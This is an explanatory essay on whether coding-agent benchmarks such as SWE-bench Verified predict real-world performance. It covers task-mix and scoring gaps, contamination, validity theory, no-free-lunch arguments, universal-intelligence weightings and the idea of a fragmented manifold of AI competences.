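# Do benchmarks of algorithmic tasks predict real-world performance? Task distributions and the manifold of competences

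## What an algorithmic task is and why its score may not carry over

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. AI developers use benchmarks to compare their models, and companies, forecasters and governments use the same scores to judge how well a system will do at real work. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. If one passes 70% of the tasks in a benchmark, will it also resolve 70% of a software team's tickets?

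METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) examines nearly the same question for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents. Leading models scored 70–75% on it at the time, but METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, thought it unlikely that they could fully resolve 75% of real code changes.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of something wrong or missing that the project's developers have since fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the fix,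 and the second passed on the old code and should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

This is algorithmic scoring, in which a program grades the result without human judgement. In holistic grading, a person, or a rubric used in place of one, judges whether the result is usable as it is. A team's tickets usually get holistic grading, because a colleague reads the patch before it goes in. The tickets also make up the agent's deployment distribution, which is the set of tasks a system will be given in use, each weighted by how often it occurs or how much it matters. Those two weightings can be very different. A team with forty requests to reword a button and one report that payments are failing probably cares most about the payment failure.

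### Two senses of "algorithmic"

An algorithmic task has a complete specification and a result that a program can check. Puzzles and competitive programming are the purest cases. For example, a solver might have to write an algorithm that finds the shortest route between two towns, given a map of roads and distances. The problem statement contains everything the solver needs.

People also call a task algorithmic when only its scoring is algorithmic. METR says it uses "algorithmic scoring", "automatic evaluation" and "verifiable tasks" loosely and interchangeably, as does much of the literature. Whether the task itself or only its scoring is algorithmic matters for coding. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) contrast self-contained puzzles, like those on the practice site LeetCode, with the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to navigate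 a large existing program before it can change anything. In one of those tasks, a user complains that a diagram tool ignores the type annotations in Python code. The complaint doesn't resemble a puzzle and leaves much about the fix unspecified, so only the task's scoring is algorithmic.

The reverse also happens. An interviewer who reads a candidate's sorting routine for clarity is grading an algorithmic task holistically.

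The reason a score may not carry over differs between the two senses. Skill at self-contained puzzles may not extend to a different sort of work. Real issues are already roughly the right sort of work, but the tests may not check everything that matters, and the issues the benchmark's makers picked may not be representative.

### Four sources of a gap

A benchmark score can differ from real-world performance because of the mix of tasks, the scoring rule, the setting, or training on tasks like those in the test.

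The difference in the mix of tasks is the easiest to see. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) classified about 14,000 messages that developers had sent to a coding agent in JetBrains programming tools. Bug fixes (25.9%) and new features (18.9%) together made up 44.8% of the messages, but they make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Some of this gap arises because the study counted messages, and a developer who wants one feature may send five messages about it. The three language models used to check the labels also agreed on only 76.1% of them. Even so, explaining code, planning and reviewing are a large part of what these developers wanted, and the benchmark barely tests them.

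Matching a benchmark to real work by task label is not enough either, because the same label can cover different tasks. FEA-Bench and FeatBench both test "feature implementation", but FEA-Bench uses changes that add new components such as functions or classes, while FeatBench uses only changes that modify existing functions. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared the reference solutions of five coding benchmarks on how widely a change spreads across the code, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central and complex the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three properties. An evaluator who knows the success rate on each type of task can sometimes reweight the score to match a team's own mix of tasks, but only for types that the benchmark contains.

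A scoring rule can leave out things that matter to the user, such as the quality of documentation, which is hard to test because documentation is free text. In one of METR's cases, an agent had to write a function that cuts a string at the boundaries between visible characters. Its code passed a thorough set of tests, but it ignored the project's existing helper function, checked types unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests or documentation of its own. METR estimated that the fixes would take 15 minutes. Shayanfar and colleagues accordingly use "resolved" to mean that the benchmark accepts the run, not that a maintainer would. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench.

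The setting is everything around the task, including the wording of the request, the chance to ask questions, and the other people involved. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, kept the code and tests, and cut the issue texts down to what real users tend to write. In their sample of real requests, 88% gave the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. All seven models they tested did worse on the shorter requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

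Slinko and colleagues instead split each issue into successive messages without dropping any requirement. Across 700 tasks and four models, the cost roughly doubled, but the success rate showed no stable change. Together, the two experiments suggest that missing information hurts performance more than the conversational format does. Kim and colleagues' controlled comparisons also support this. A casual tone made little difference, while stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by about 8 points.

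Real users can supply the missing information later. *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection of real coding sessions from which Kim and colleagues took their requests, consists mostly of exchanges that run over several turns, so a test with a single terse message may overstate the loss. But the agent then has to handle the exchange well, and in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where agents must solve the task through dialogue with a user, the better coding models were not always better at working with the user. Even teams that use scores only to rank models therefore have reason for caution, since the ranking, like the percentage, may not carry over to real use.

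The last source is training. In the crudest case, the developer has trained the model on the test itself. When OpenAI had one model probe three others for memory of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash could produce details of the issue and the official fix, including line numbers, from a task's identifier alone. A subtler case is training on tasks that resemble the test. Developers now improve models with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. METR reasons that models trained this way should do better on work that a program can score than on other work.

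Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses "benchmaxxing", in which developers chase scores while their models lag in the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. It also reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that their developers probably never trained them on. Training on similar tasks makes a score misleading only to the extent that the gains don't carry over to other work. For work that is hard to check, nobody yet knows how much they carry over.

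### Scores can also be too low

Most of these examples flatter the agent. Plenty of errors go the other way.

The diagram-tool task is one of them. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem but gives its function another name will fail. In another task, the tests cover three separate issues but the description mentions only one. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the reviewed tasks were chosen for their difficulty, but the faulty tasks still make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. Even a very capable agent would struggle to score above 84% without having memorized the answers.

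Brand and Denain earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, based on a manual check of 40 tasks that five leading submissions had all failed. OpenAI's larger review suggests that this estimate was too low. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's report, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

A single score can combine errors that raise it with errors that lower it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case while recalling release notes that described the unstated requirement. SWE-Bench Pro has the same problem. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found some tests so strict that they fail correct work and others so thin that they pass incomplete work, and it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Yet the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. Even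 a model that passed every sound task would need about ten percentage points from broken ones to reach that rate. Those points could come from thin tests, lucky guesses or memory, and the total score doesn't show which.

Weak tooling lowers scores too. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own scaffold, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different one. A team with good software and well-written prompts might do better than a published score suggests. So might a team that sends patches back with comments, since the agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback.

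### Validity, and why more tasks do not supply it

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also use test scores to make claims about abilities that nobody can observe directly. They call such an ability a construct, and AI researchers have adopted their terms. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole ability, so a test of "coding" with no debugging is incomplete. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with, or predict, a trusted outside measure, such as expert review of the same code. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for tasks, settings and users outside the test.

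The question about the team's tickets is one of external validity, and the number of tickets the agent closed would serve as a criterion. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, adds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. The same 70% can be decent evidence that an agent fixes small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, but poor evidence of how it would handle vague tickets in a private codebase. Annotators estimated that around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

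A natural response is to collect more tasks. To see what that buys, let *s* be the agent's score, *b* the success rate it would have on an endless supply of tasks chosen the way the benchmark's were, and *d* its success rate on the deployment distribution. Then

*s* − *d* = (*s* − *b*) + (*b* − *d*).

The first bracket is sampling error. If the tasks are independent draws and *b* is 70%, the 95% margin is about 4 points either way with 500 tasks and about 1.3 points with 5,000. The second bracket does not depend on the number of tasks. If the agent would resolve only 45% of the team's tickets, the benchmark is 25 points too high in both cases, and the narrower error bars with 5,000 tasks make the wrong answer look more certain.

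Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about single answers by modelling a system's result on one item as *Y* = λθ + γ*N* + *z*. θ is the ability of interest, *N* is an irrelevant trait of the system, such as a preference for the first option in multiple-choice questions, λ and γ are the weights that the item gives to each, and *z* is whatever is peculiar to that system on that item. Averaging over many items shrinks the contribution of *z* but not that of *N*, which shifts the results in the same direction on item after item. Memorised solutions behave like *N*. A benchmark can therefore produce almost identical rankings every time and still measure something other than the ability of interest.

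How close *b* comes to *d* depends on how the tasks are chosen. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and many relied at least partly on whatever data was convenient. They argue that a small, well-sampled set can support a claim better than a large one. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's results on AIME questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers, even if the benchmark included another thousand questions from the same exam.

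## Theory: when results on one set of tasks hold for another

A benchmark of unrepresentative tasks can still match a system's success rate in deployment if the system does about equally well on the benchmark tasks and the deployment tasks. How likely that is depends on how much the two sets of tasks differ and how much the system's success varies from task to task.

### Two averages of the same success rates

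Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over the tasks in its environment. The same idea gives a formula for deployment. Let *f*(*t*) be the system's success rate on task *t*, and let *q*(*t*) be the weight of that task in deployment, with all the weights adding up to 1. The success rate in deployment is then a weighted sum:

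*d* = Σ *q*(*t*) *f*(*t*).

The benchmark has weights of its own. If *p*(*t*) is how often its makers would pick task *t* if they went on choosing tasks in the same way, the expected score is *b* = Σ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*), and the gap is

*b* − *d* = Σ [*p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)] *f*(*t*).

The gap is zero if the two mixes have the same weights or if the system's success rate, *f*, is the same for every task. Otherwise, the gap is at most the share of weight that would have to move to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by the difference between the system's best and worst success rates. If half the weight would have to move and success rates run from 40% to 90%, the gap is at most 25 points.

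Both sums use the same *f*, which assumes that the benchmark and the user have the same criteria for success. If a benchmark's tests accept patches that a maintainer would reject, changing the weights won't correct the mismatch.

### Reweighting by type of task

Nobody knows *f* for every single task, but an evaluator can sort tasks into types and measure the success rate on each type. Let *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ be the shares of type *k* in the benchmark and in deployment, and let *a*ₖ and *c*ₖ be the system's average success on that type in each. Grouping the terms of the two sums gives

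*b* = Σ *P*ₖ *a*ₖ and *d* = Σ *Q*ₖ *c*ₖ.

The benchmark results give *a*ₖ, and the evaluator has to get *Q*ₖ from another source, such as records of use. Because *c*ₖ is unknown, reweighting substitutes *a*ₖ for it and estimates *d* as Σ *Q*ₖ *a*ₖ. This estimate is correct under two conditions. The coverage condition is that every task type found in deployment also occurs in the benchmark, since otherwise there is no *a*ₖ to use. The matching condition is that success within each type is the same in the benchmark and in deployment, so that *a*ₖ = *c*ₖ.

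Here is an example in which coverage fails:

| Type of task | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly specified | 0.9 | 80% | 30% |
| Vague | 0.4 | 20% | 50% |
| Never tested | unknown | 0% | 20% |

The benchmark score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If *u* is the unknown success rate on the untested type, the success rate in deployment is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2*u* = 0.47 + 0.2*u*.

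Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the estimate ranges from 0.47 to 0.67. The benchmark score of 0.80 is above that range, so it is too high even if the system never fails on the untested type. The range is 20 points wide because the untested type makes up 20% of the deployment, and running more tasks of the clear or vague types won't narrow it.

An evaluator who leaves out the untested type and rescales the rest gets 0.47 / 0.8, or about 0.59, but is then assuming that *u* is also about 0.59. One who thinks the untested tasks are at least as hard as the vague ones could instead cap *u* at 0.4, which caps the estimate at 0.55. Either assumption needs a reason, usually that the untested tasks resemble tested ones and that success changes smoothly between similar tasks.

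The matching condition is easier to overlook because the benchmark results don't show when it fails. If the vague tickets in deployment are vaguer than those in the benchmark and the system solves only 30% of them, the range drops to 0.42–0.62. In *RealSWE*, success fell in this way when the requests became as short as real ones, although each task kept its type.

Finer task types help with matching, because tasks labelled "vague bug report in a large, unfamiliar codebase" have less room for hidden differences than tasks labelled "vague". But they also make coverage harder and leave fewer tasks in each type. Sampling error already matters in the example. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, only 100 of them are vague, and those 100 make up half the weight of the deployment estimate. The 95% margin is about 3 points for the original score but about 5 points for the reweighted one, which widens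 the range to roughly 0.42–0.72.

Reweighting can also separate systems that have the same benchmark score. Suppose a second system solves 80% of clear tasks and 80% of vague ones. It also scores 0.80 on the benchmark, but its deployment estimate is 0.64 + 0.2*u*, which is 17 points higher than the first system's if the two do equally well on the untested type.

Dhar and colleagues make a similar point about difficulty. Two models with the same average can fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other on trivial ones. They recommend plotting success against difficulty and measuring how tightly a model's successes cluster along that scale. They claim that this measure is stable when the distribution of tasks shifts, which is true if only the proportions of easy and hard tasks change. But each point on the curve is an average over all tasks of that difficulty, so the curve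 moves if, say, the hard tasks change from long proofs to ambiguous requests. The matching condition applies here too, because difficulty is one way of sorting tasks into types.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The range of 0.47 to 0.67 assumes that nothing is known about the untested type. A well-known theorem seems to justify even more pessimism. David Wolpert proved that every learning algorithm has an average accuracy of 50% on examples it has not seen, across all possible problems with two labels (explained in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*).

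The proof works by pairing problems. Suppose an algorithm is given the labels of nine items and must predict the tenth. Each problem in which the tenth label is 0 can be paired with one that has the same first nine labels but a tenth label of 1. The algorithm gets the same data in both cases and makes the same prediction, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. Any algorithm is therefore right on exactly half of the problems.

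Now let the labels be a system's passes and failures. If every pattern of passes and failures were equally likely, 500 benchmark results would carry no information about the next task, even one from the same benchmark. This suggests that something is wrong with the premise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, identify the flaw as the uniform distribution over problems. Assuming this distribution already means that the known labels are no evidence about the others.

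Real problems don't look like uniform draws, as Goldblum and colleagues show using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string with a pattern has a short program, but a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. The chance that a random string can be shortened by *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), which for 20 bits is about one in 500,000. Yet Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by far more than would be likely by chance.

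They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks learned to predict well even though the tables had no spatial structure. So quite different problems can share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle them.

Another version of the theorem doesn't assume a uniform distribution. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. So no system is good at everything, but this doesn't show that any of the tasks it does badly on will turn up in a particular deployment.

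The theorem therefore rules out proving transfer without assumptions, but it doesn't establish how much transfer there is. The evidence of shared structure doesn't establish that either, because low complexity is a weak property. A programming puzzle and a badly written ticket could both have low complexity, yet a coding agent might solve only one of them.

### Proposals for weighting all tasks

If uniform weights are wrong, perhaps some other set of weights would suit every purpose, and evaluators would no longer have to argue about each deployment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious proposal of this kind. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

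Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, which is at most 1, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight. Some weighting of this sort is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments and have them add up to 1. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, as Legg and Hutter point out, since their weights aren't uniform.

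The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was superb at chess, but it would score very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing in the many simpler environments. A basic program that tracks which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

The weighting has serious problems as a guide to real work. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, though Legg and Hutter suggest computable substitutes that also take running time into account. The weights also fall very fast as complexity rises. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. A ticket in a large private codebase presumably takes far more bits to describe than a sorting puzzle, so it would have almost no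 effect on the score. These weights therefore can't replace deployment weights, though Legg and Hutter were trying to define intelligence, not to forecast performance at a job.

The weights are also less objective than they look, because complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An evaluator who chooses this machine indirectly chooses the weights. Legg and Hutter consider this a minor matter because changing the machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But *K* is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitable choice of weights, any computable strategy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hibbard observes in *Ethical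 Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an evaluator can choose the machine so that a single environment of their choice almost entirely determines an agent's score.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of intelligence needs a defined scope of tasks. He rejects the search for one absolute scale, considers the value of one scope over another subjective, and argues that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans.

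He also objects to measuring skill, because developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or adding training data, without making the system better at other tasks. His simplest example is a table that stores situations with the right response to each and looks up the closest match. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would be useless outside that game.

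Chess misled researchers in this way. People need planning and reasoning to play chess well, so many researchers expected a machine that played well to have those abilities too, but Deep Blue won without them. A test that is a good sign of broad ability in people can therefore be a poor sign of it in machines. Chollet gives the later example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It played with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI Five's public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

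Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Tests of intelligence should use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, because developers can otherwise solve the tasks themselves and pass the solutions on to the system.

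Skill gained by training on many similar tasks is still useful to someone who wants those tasks done. Chollet accepts that optimising for a single task makes sense when the measure captures exactly what one wants. In the worked example, a success rate of 0.9 on clear tasks is a fair forecast for clear tasks in deployment, however the developers achieved it, as long as the matching condition holds. How they achieved it matters much more for the untested 20%. If they reached 0.9 by training the system on thousands of similar tasks, the score is weak evidence about *u*, and a test of how well the system learns unfamiliar tasks might be more informative.

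It is uncertain whether such a test does so. Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, consists of abstract visual puzzles that people find easy and that are designed to resist memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC's puzzles are also algorithmic tasks, so results on them may not transfer either. Dhar and colleagues compared models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, where users choose between models' answers, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily have higher ratings. This evidence is limited because it consists of charts of model scores, and because a user preferring a model's answer is not the same as the model finishing a piece of work.

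Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, start from the opposite end and let the evaluator choose the weights openly. They study models that turn images into lists of numbers, called features, which a simple classifier can then use. A task is a way of sorting a fixed set of images into classes, and there are astronomically many of these. To decide which are likely, they take a kernel, a table *K* (unrelated to the complexity *K* above) that gives the similarity of every pair of images. If *G* is a table with a 1 wherever two images share a class and a 0 elsewhere, the probability of a task is proportional to

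exp(Tr(*GK*) / *T*).

Tr(*GK*) adds up the similarities of all pairs that share a class, so tasks that group similar images together are more likely. The temperature *T* sets how strong this preference is. The probability that images *i* and *j* share a class is σ(*K*ᵢⱼ/*T*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). For a pair with similarity 0.8, that is 98% at a temperature of 0.2 but only 52% at a temperature of 8. As *T* rises, every pair approaches 50% and every table *G* becomes equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

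These probabilities let them calculate a model's expected result over all tasks without running any. If *M* is the tested model's table of similarities, the model's expected agreement with a random task is Σ *M*ᵢⱼ σ(*K*ᵢⱼ/*T*), and a similar formula gives the variance. But some tables *G* don't correspond to any sorting into classes, because they put A with B and B with C but not A with C. So to get usable tasks, Patel and Balestriero wrote a quick procedure that labels images one at a time, favouring the class whose members each image most resembles.

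They tried that procedure on 33 vision models. Models with higher average accuracy also varied less from task to task, and the calculated figures correlated imperfectly with the measured accuracy. The EfficientNet models did best in the calculated results, but the kernel that defined the likely tasks also came from an EfficientNet model, so the choice of weights may have favoured them.

Patel and Balestriero acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method works for language models. Applying it to coding agents would be harder still, because a ticket isn't a way of sorting a fixed set of items. A kernel also expresses an assumption about which tasks are realistic, so an evaluator would have to compare it with records of actual use before treating the average as a forecast.

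### What a larger number of tasks can guarantee

Dhar and colleagues take a different route. They leave the target distribution *Q* unspecified and ask how well a sample of tasks from it represents the whole. A "task" here is a whole kind of problem with many examples, such as summarising news articles. The evaluator draws *n* tasks from *Q*, tests the model on *m* examples of each, and averages the errors. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the distance between this average and the true average error over *Q* is at most of the order of

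√((*C* + ln(*n*/δ)) / *m*) + √((*C* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

where *C* reflects the complexity of the set of models under consideration. The left-hand term covers the uncertainty about each task, which shrinks with more examples. The right-hand term covers the uncertainty about tasks the evaluator didn't draw, and only more tasks can reduce it.

The paper then states a much stronger result, in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). This doesn't follow from the bound above. With 25 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, 1/√(*nm*) is 0.002, while 1/√*m* + 1/√*n* is 0.21. These figures show how different the two claims are, but they aren't error rates, because they leave out *C*, δ and constant factors.

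The variance for a single fixed system makes the mistake easier to see. If its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and σ² is the average variance of individual results within a task, then the variance of its average score is

τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*).

Only the error from individual examples shrinks with *nm*. If τ is 20 percentage points, 25 tasks leave a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, no matter how many examples the evaluator adds to each task. The stronger claim would be right if τ were zero, but then every task would have the same success rate and one task would be enough.

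The corrected bound still supports the paper's practical advice to test on many different tasks. It can't show that a benchmark represents a deployment, because the proof requires *n* independent draws from *Q*. If *Q* is the deployment distribution, the proof already assumes that the benchmark represents it. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark makers sample at random from any defined set of tasks, let alone from the tasks their readers will face. If the draws come from the benchmark's distribution instead, the proof shows only that the average approaches *b*.

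The tasks may also not be independent. In SWE-bench Verified, nearly half of the tasks come from one of the twelve projects. For predicting how an agent will do in a new codebase, the relevant sample is the projects rather than the tasks. Even if the other eleven projects shared the remaining tasks equally, the benchmark would average out differences between projects only about as well as four equally represented projects would. If success rates varied between projects with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation alone would give a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, compared with the 4 points expected from 500 independent tasks.

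Dhar and colleagues build on Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), which studied how learning several related tasks can make new ones easier to learn. Baxter warned that treating too many tasks as related could make learning worse, and that it isn't always clear whether a task belongs to a related set. An evaluator who wants to narrow the range for the untested 20% has to decide whether tasks the system has never tried belong to such a set.

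## The idea of a manifold of real-world competences

The phrase "manifold of competences" has no agreed formal definition. It comes from online discussions of AI, where one commenter described benchmarks as attempts to measure a "cognitive manifold" by sampling it at points. The commenter argued that AI developers have built an intelligence whose manifold is much more fragmented than a person's. On this view, an employer can learn a lot about a person from a few good exam results because a person's abilities are connected, but can conclude much less from the same results for an AI system, because there could be gaps between the tested points.

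The idea matters for deployment tasks that no benchmark covers. Forecasts for these tasks usually assume that success changes smoothly between similar tasks, which is a much riskier assumption for AI systems than for people if AI competence is fragmented.

### What a manifold is

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, even if it curves overall. The Earth's surface is the standard example. It sits in three-dimensional space, but a flat map works well for a single town, and two numbers, latitude and longitude, locate any point on it. A tangled thread in a room is also a manifold, but only one number, the distance along the thread, is needed to locate a point on it.

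Task space is the set of all tasks anyone could pose, with some notion of how similar two tasks are. It includes countless tasks that nobody wants done, such as sorting random words by their third letter and deleting every seventh one. In the manifold picture, the tasks that people do want done occupy only a thin part of this space, like the thread in the room.

Competence is then like temperature on the Earth's surface, with a value at every point, and benchmarks are like weather stations. A forecaster with stations in Paris and Brussels can estimate the temperature in a town between them, because temperature rarely jumps over short distances. The estimate depends on how temperature varies from place to place, which can't be worked out from the shape of the Earth alone.

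The phrase "fragmented manifold" confuses the space of tasks with a system's performance across it. The tasks are the same whoever does them, so the fragments are more sensibly read as parts of the region where a system succeeds, say, at least 80% of the time. For a person that region might be one large patch, and for an AI system many small patches with gaps between them.

### Structure, smoothness and correlation

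Someone who talks about a manifold of competences could be making any of three claims.

One claim is that the tasks people need done fill only a small, orderly part of task space. Bug reports, for example, might differ mainly in how clear they are, how much code they involve and how unusual the fault is, so a few numbers would describe each report fairly well.

Another is about smoothness: a system's success rate changes gradually between similar tasks.

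The remaining claim is that scores on different tests correlate, so test takers who score well on one tend to score well on others. Psychologists found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and call it the positive manifold. The shared word "manifold" is unfortunate, because a correlation compares test takers with each other, while smoothness concerns one test taker's results on different tasks.

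Even two of these claims together don't imply the third. Suppose all real tasks lie on a line from purely visual to purely verbal. One system's success rate falls steadily from 90% at the visual end to 50% at the verbal end, and another's rises from 50% to 90%. The tasks have a simple structure and both success rates vary smoothly, but the system that is better at one end is worse at the other, so scores at the two ends correlate negatively.

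Now suppose three systems have success rates of 50%, 60% and 70% on most tasks on the line, but only 5%, 6% and 7% on certain tasks scattered along it. Scores on any two tasks correlate perfectly across the three systems, yet every system's success rate drops by at least 45 points between some tasks that are close together. So structure and correlation don't guarantee that success rates vary smoothly along the line.

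Finally, three systems could have success rates of 50%, 60% and 70% on every possible task. Their performance would be perfectly smooth, and their scores on any two tasks would be perfectly correlated, even if the tasks people need done were scattered at random.

The example with scattered failures should worry evaluators most. Researchers can calculate correlations from tables of benchmark scores, but scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if every system has the same gap between them.

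### How smoothness supports a forecast

Let *f*(*t*) again be a system's success rate on task *t*, and let *D*(*t*, *t*′) be the distance between two tasks. Smoothness then means that

|*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t*′)| ≤ *L* × *D*(*t*, *t*′)

for every pair of tasks. The number *L*, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, is the most that success can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on a tested task, and a user cares about an untested task at a distance of 0.2. If *L* is 0.5, the success rate on the untested task is at least 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. If *L* is 4, the lower bound falls to 0.9 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.1. A second test with the same result, at the same distance on the other side of the untested task, would not raise the lower bound.

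These are worst cases. A system with an *L* of 4 might well succeed 90% of the time on the untested task too, but the evaluator couldn't rule out a success rate of 10%. If *L* were about 0.5 for people and about 4 for AI systems, the same test result would justify a confident forecast for a person but almost no forecast for an AI system. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has established either.

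Smoothness also determines how precisely an evaluator can estimate the overall success rate in the earlier example, where 20% of a deployment was untested and the overall rate was 0.47 + 0.2*u*. Suppose the system succeeds on each vague task 40% of the time and every untested task lies within 0.2 of a vague one. With an *L* of 0.5, *u* must be between 0.3 and 0.5, which narrows the overall estimate from 0.47–0.67 to 0.53–0.57. With an *L* of 4, *u* could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the estimate doesn't narrow.

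Structure determines how many tests an evaluator needs. Suppose the goal is to guarantee a success rate of at least 0.7 everywhere, and every tested task gives 0.9. Each test then covers tasks up to a distance of 0.4 if *L* is 0.5, but only up to 0.05 if *L* is 4. If the tasks lie on a line of length 1, two well-placed tests are enough with the lower *L* and ten with the higher one. If the tasks vary in five independent ways, each on a scale of length 1, and distance is the largest difference on any scale, the numbers rise to 2⁵ = 32 and 10⁵ = 100,000. A benchmark of 500 tasks could be enough for the smooth system but would cover at most 0.5% of the space for the jagged one.

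### Why AI systems might be more fragmented than people

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) makes the most direct argument for fragmentation. He argues that a language model can be extremely good at one task and bad at a very similar one, even when any person who could do one could do the other. He doesn't think people's weak subjects are comparable, because the gaps he describes are between similar tasks within a subject. He therefore pictures a model's competence as a set of separate points with their immediate surroundings, where the points are the problems whose solutions were in the training data.

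Ruthenis contrasts this with a connected region whose shape people don't yet understand. Evaluators could gradually map such a region and then predict performance within it, but if competence consists of isolated points, each test is informative only about similar tasks.

His evidence is mostly complaints that models are unreliable and that users can't predict what they will be good at. Those complaints are consistent with competences being isolated points, but also with competences forming a connected region that users haven't learned to navigate. He wrote in March 2025 about models that developers have since replaced, so his description is better treated as a hypothesis about current systems than as a finding.

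The usual explanation for fragmentation is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Any benchmark with algorithmic scoring could also serve as a training environment. Such a benchmark overstates real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the environments developers already train on, and such tasks are hard to build. Benchmarks therefore tend to test the competences that training has raised most, even if no developer has seen the test.

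Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, thinks that developers also target benchmarks. He writes that teams at AI companies build training environments near the small regions of task space that benchmarks occupy, and that models develop spikes of ability there. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he writes. Karpathy, an AI researcher, is describing his impression of the industry and offers no measurements.

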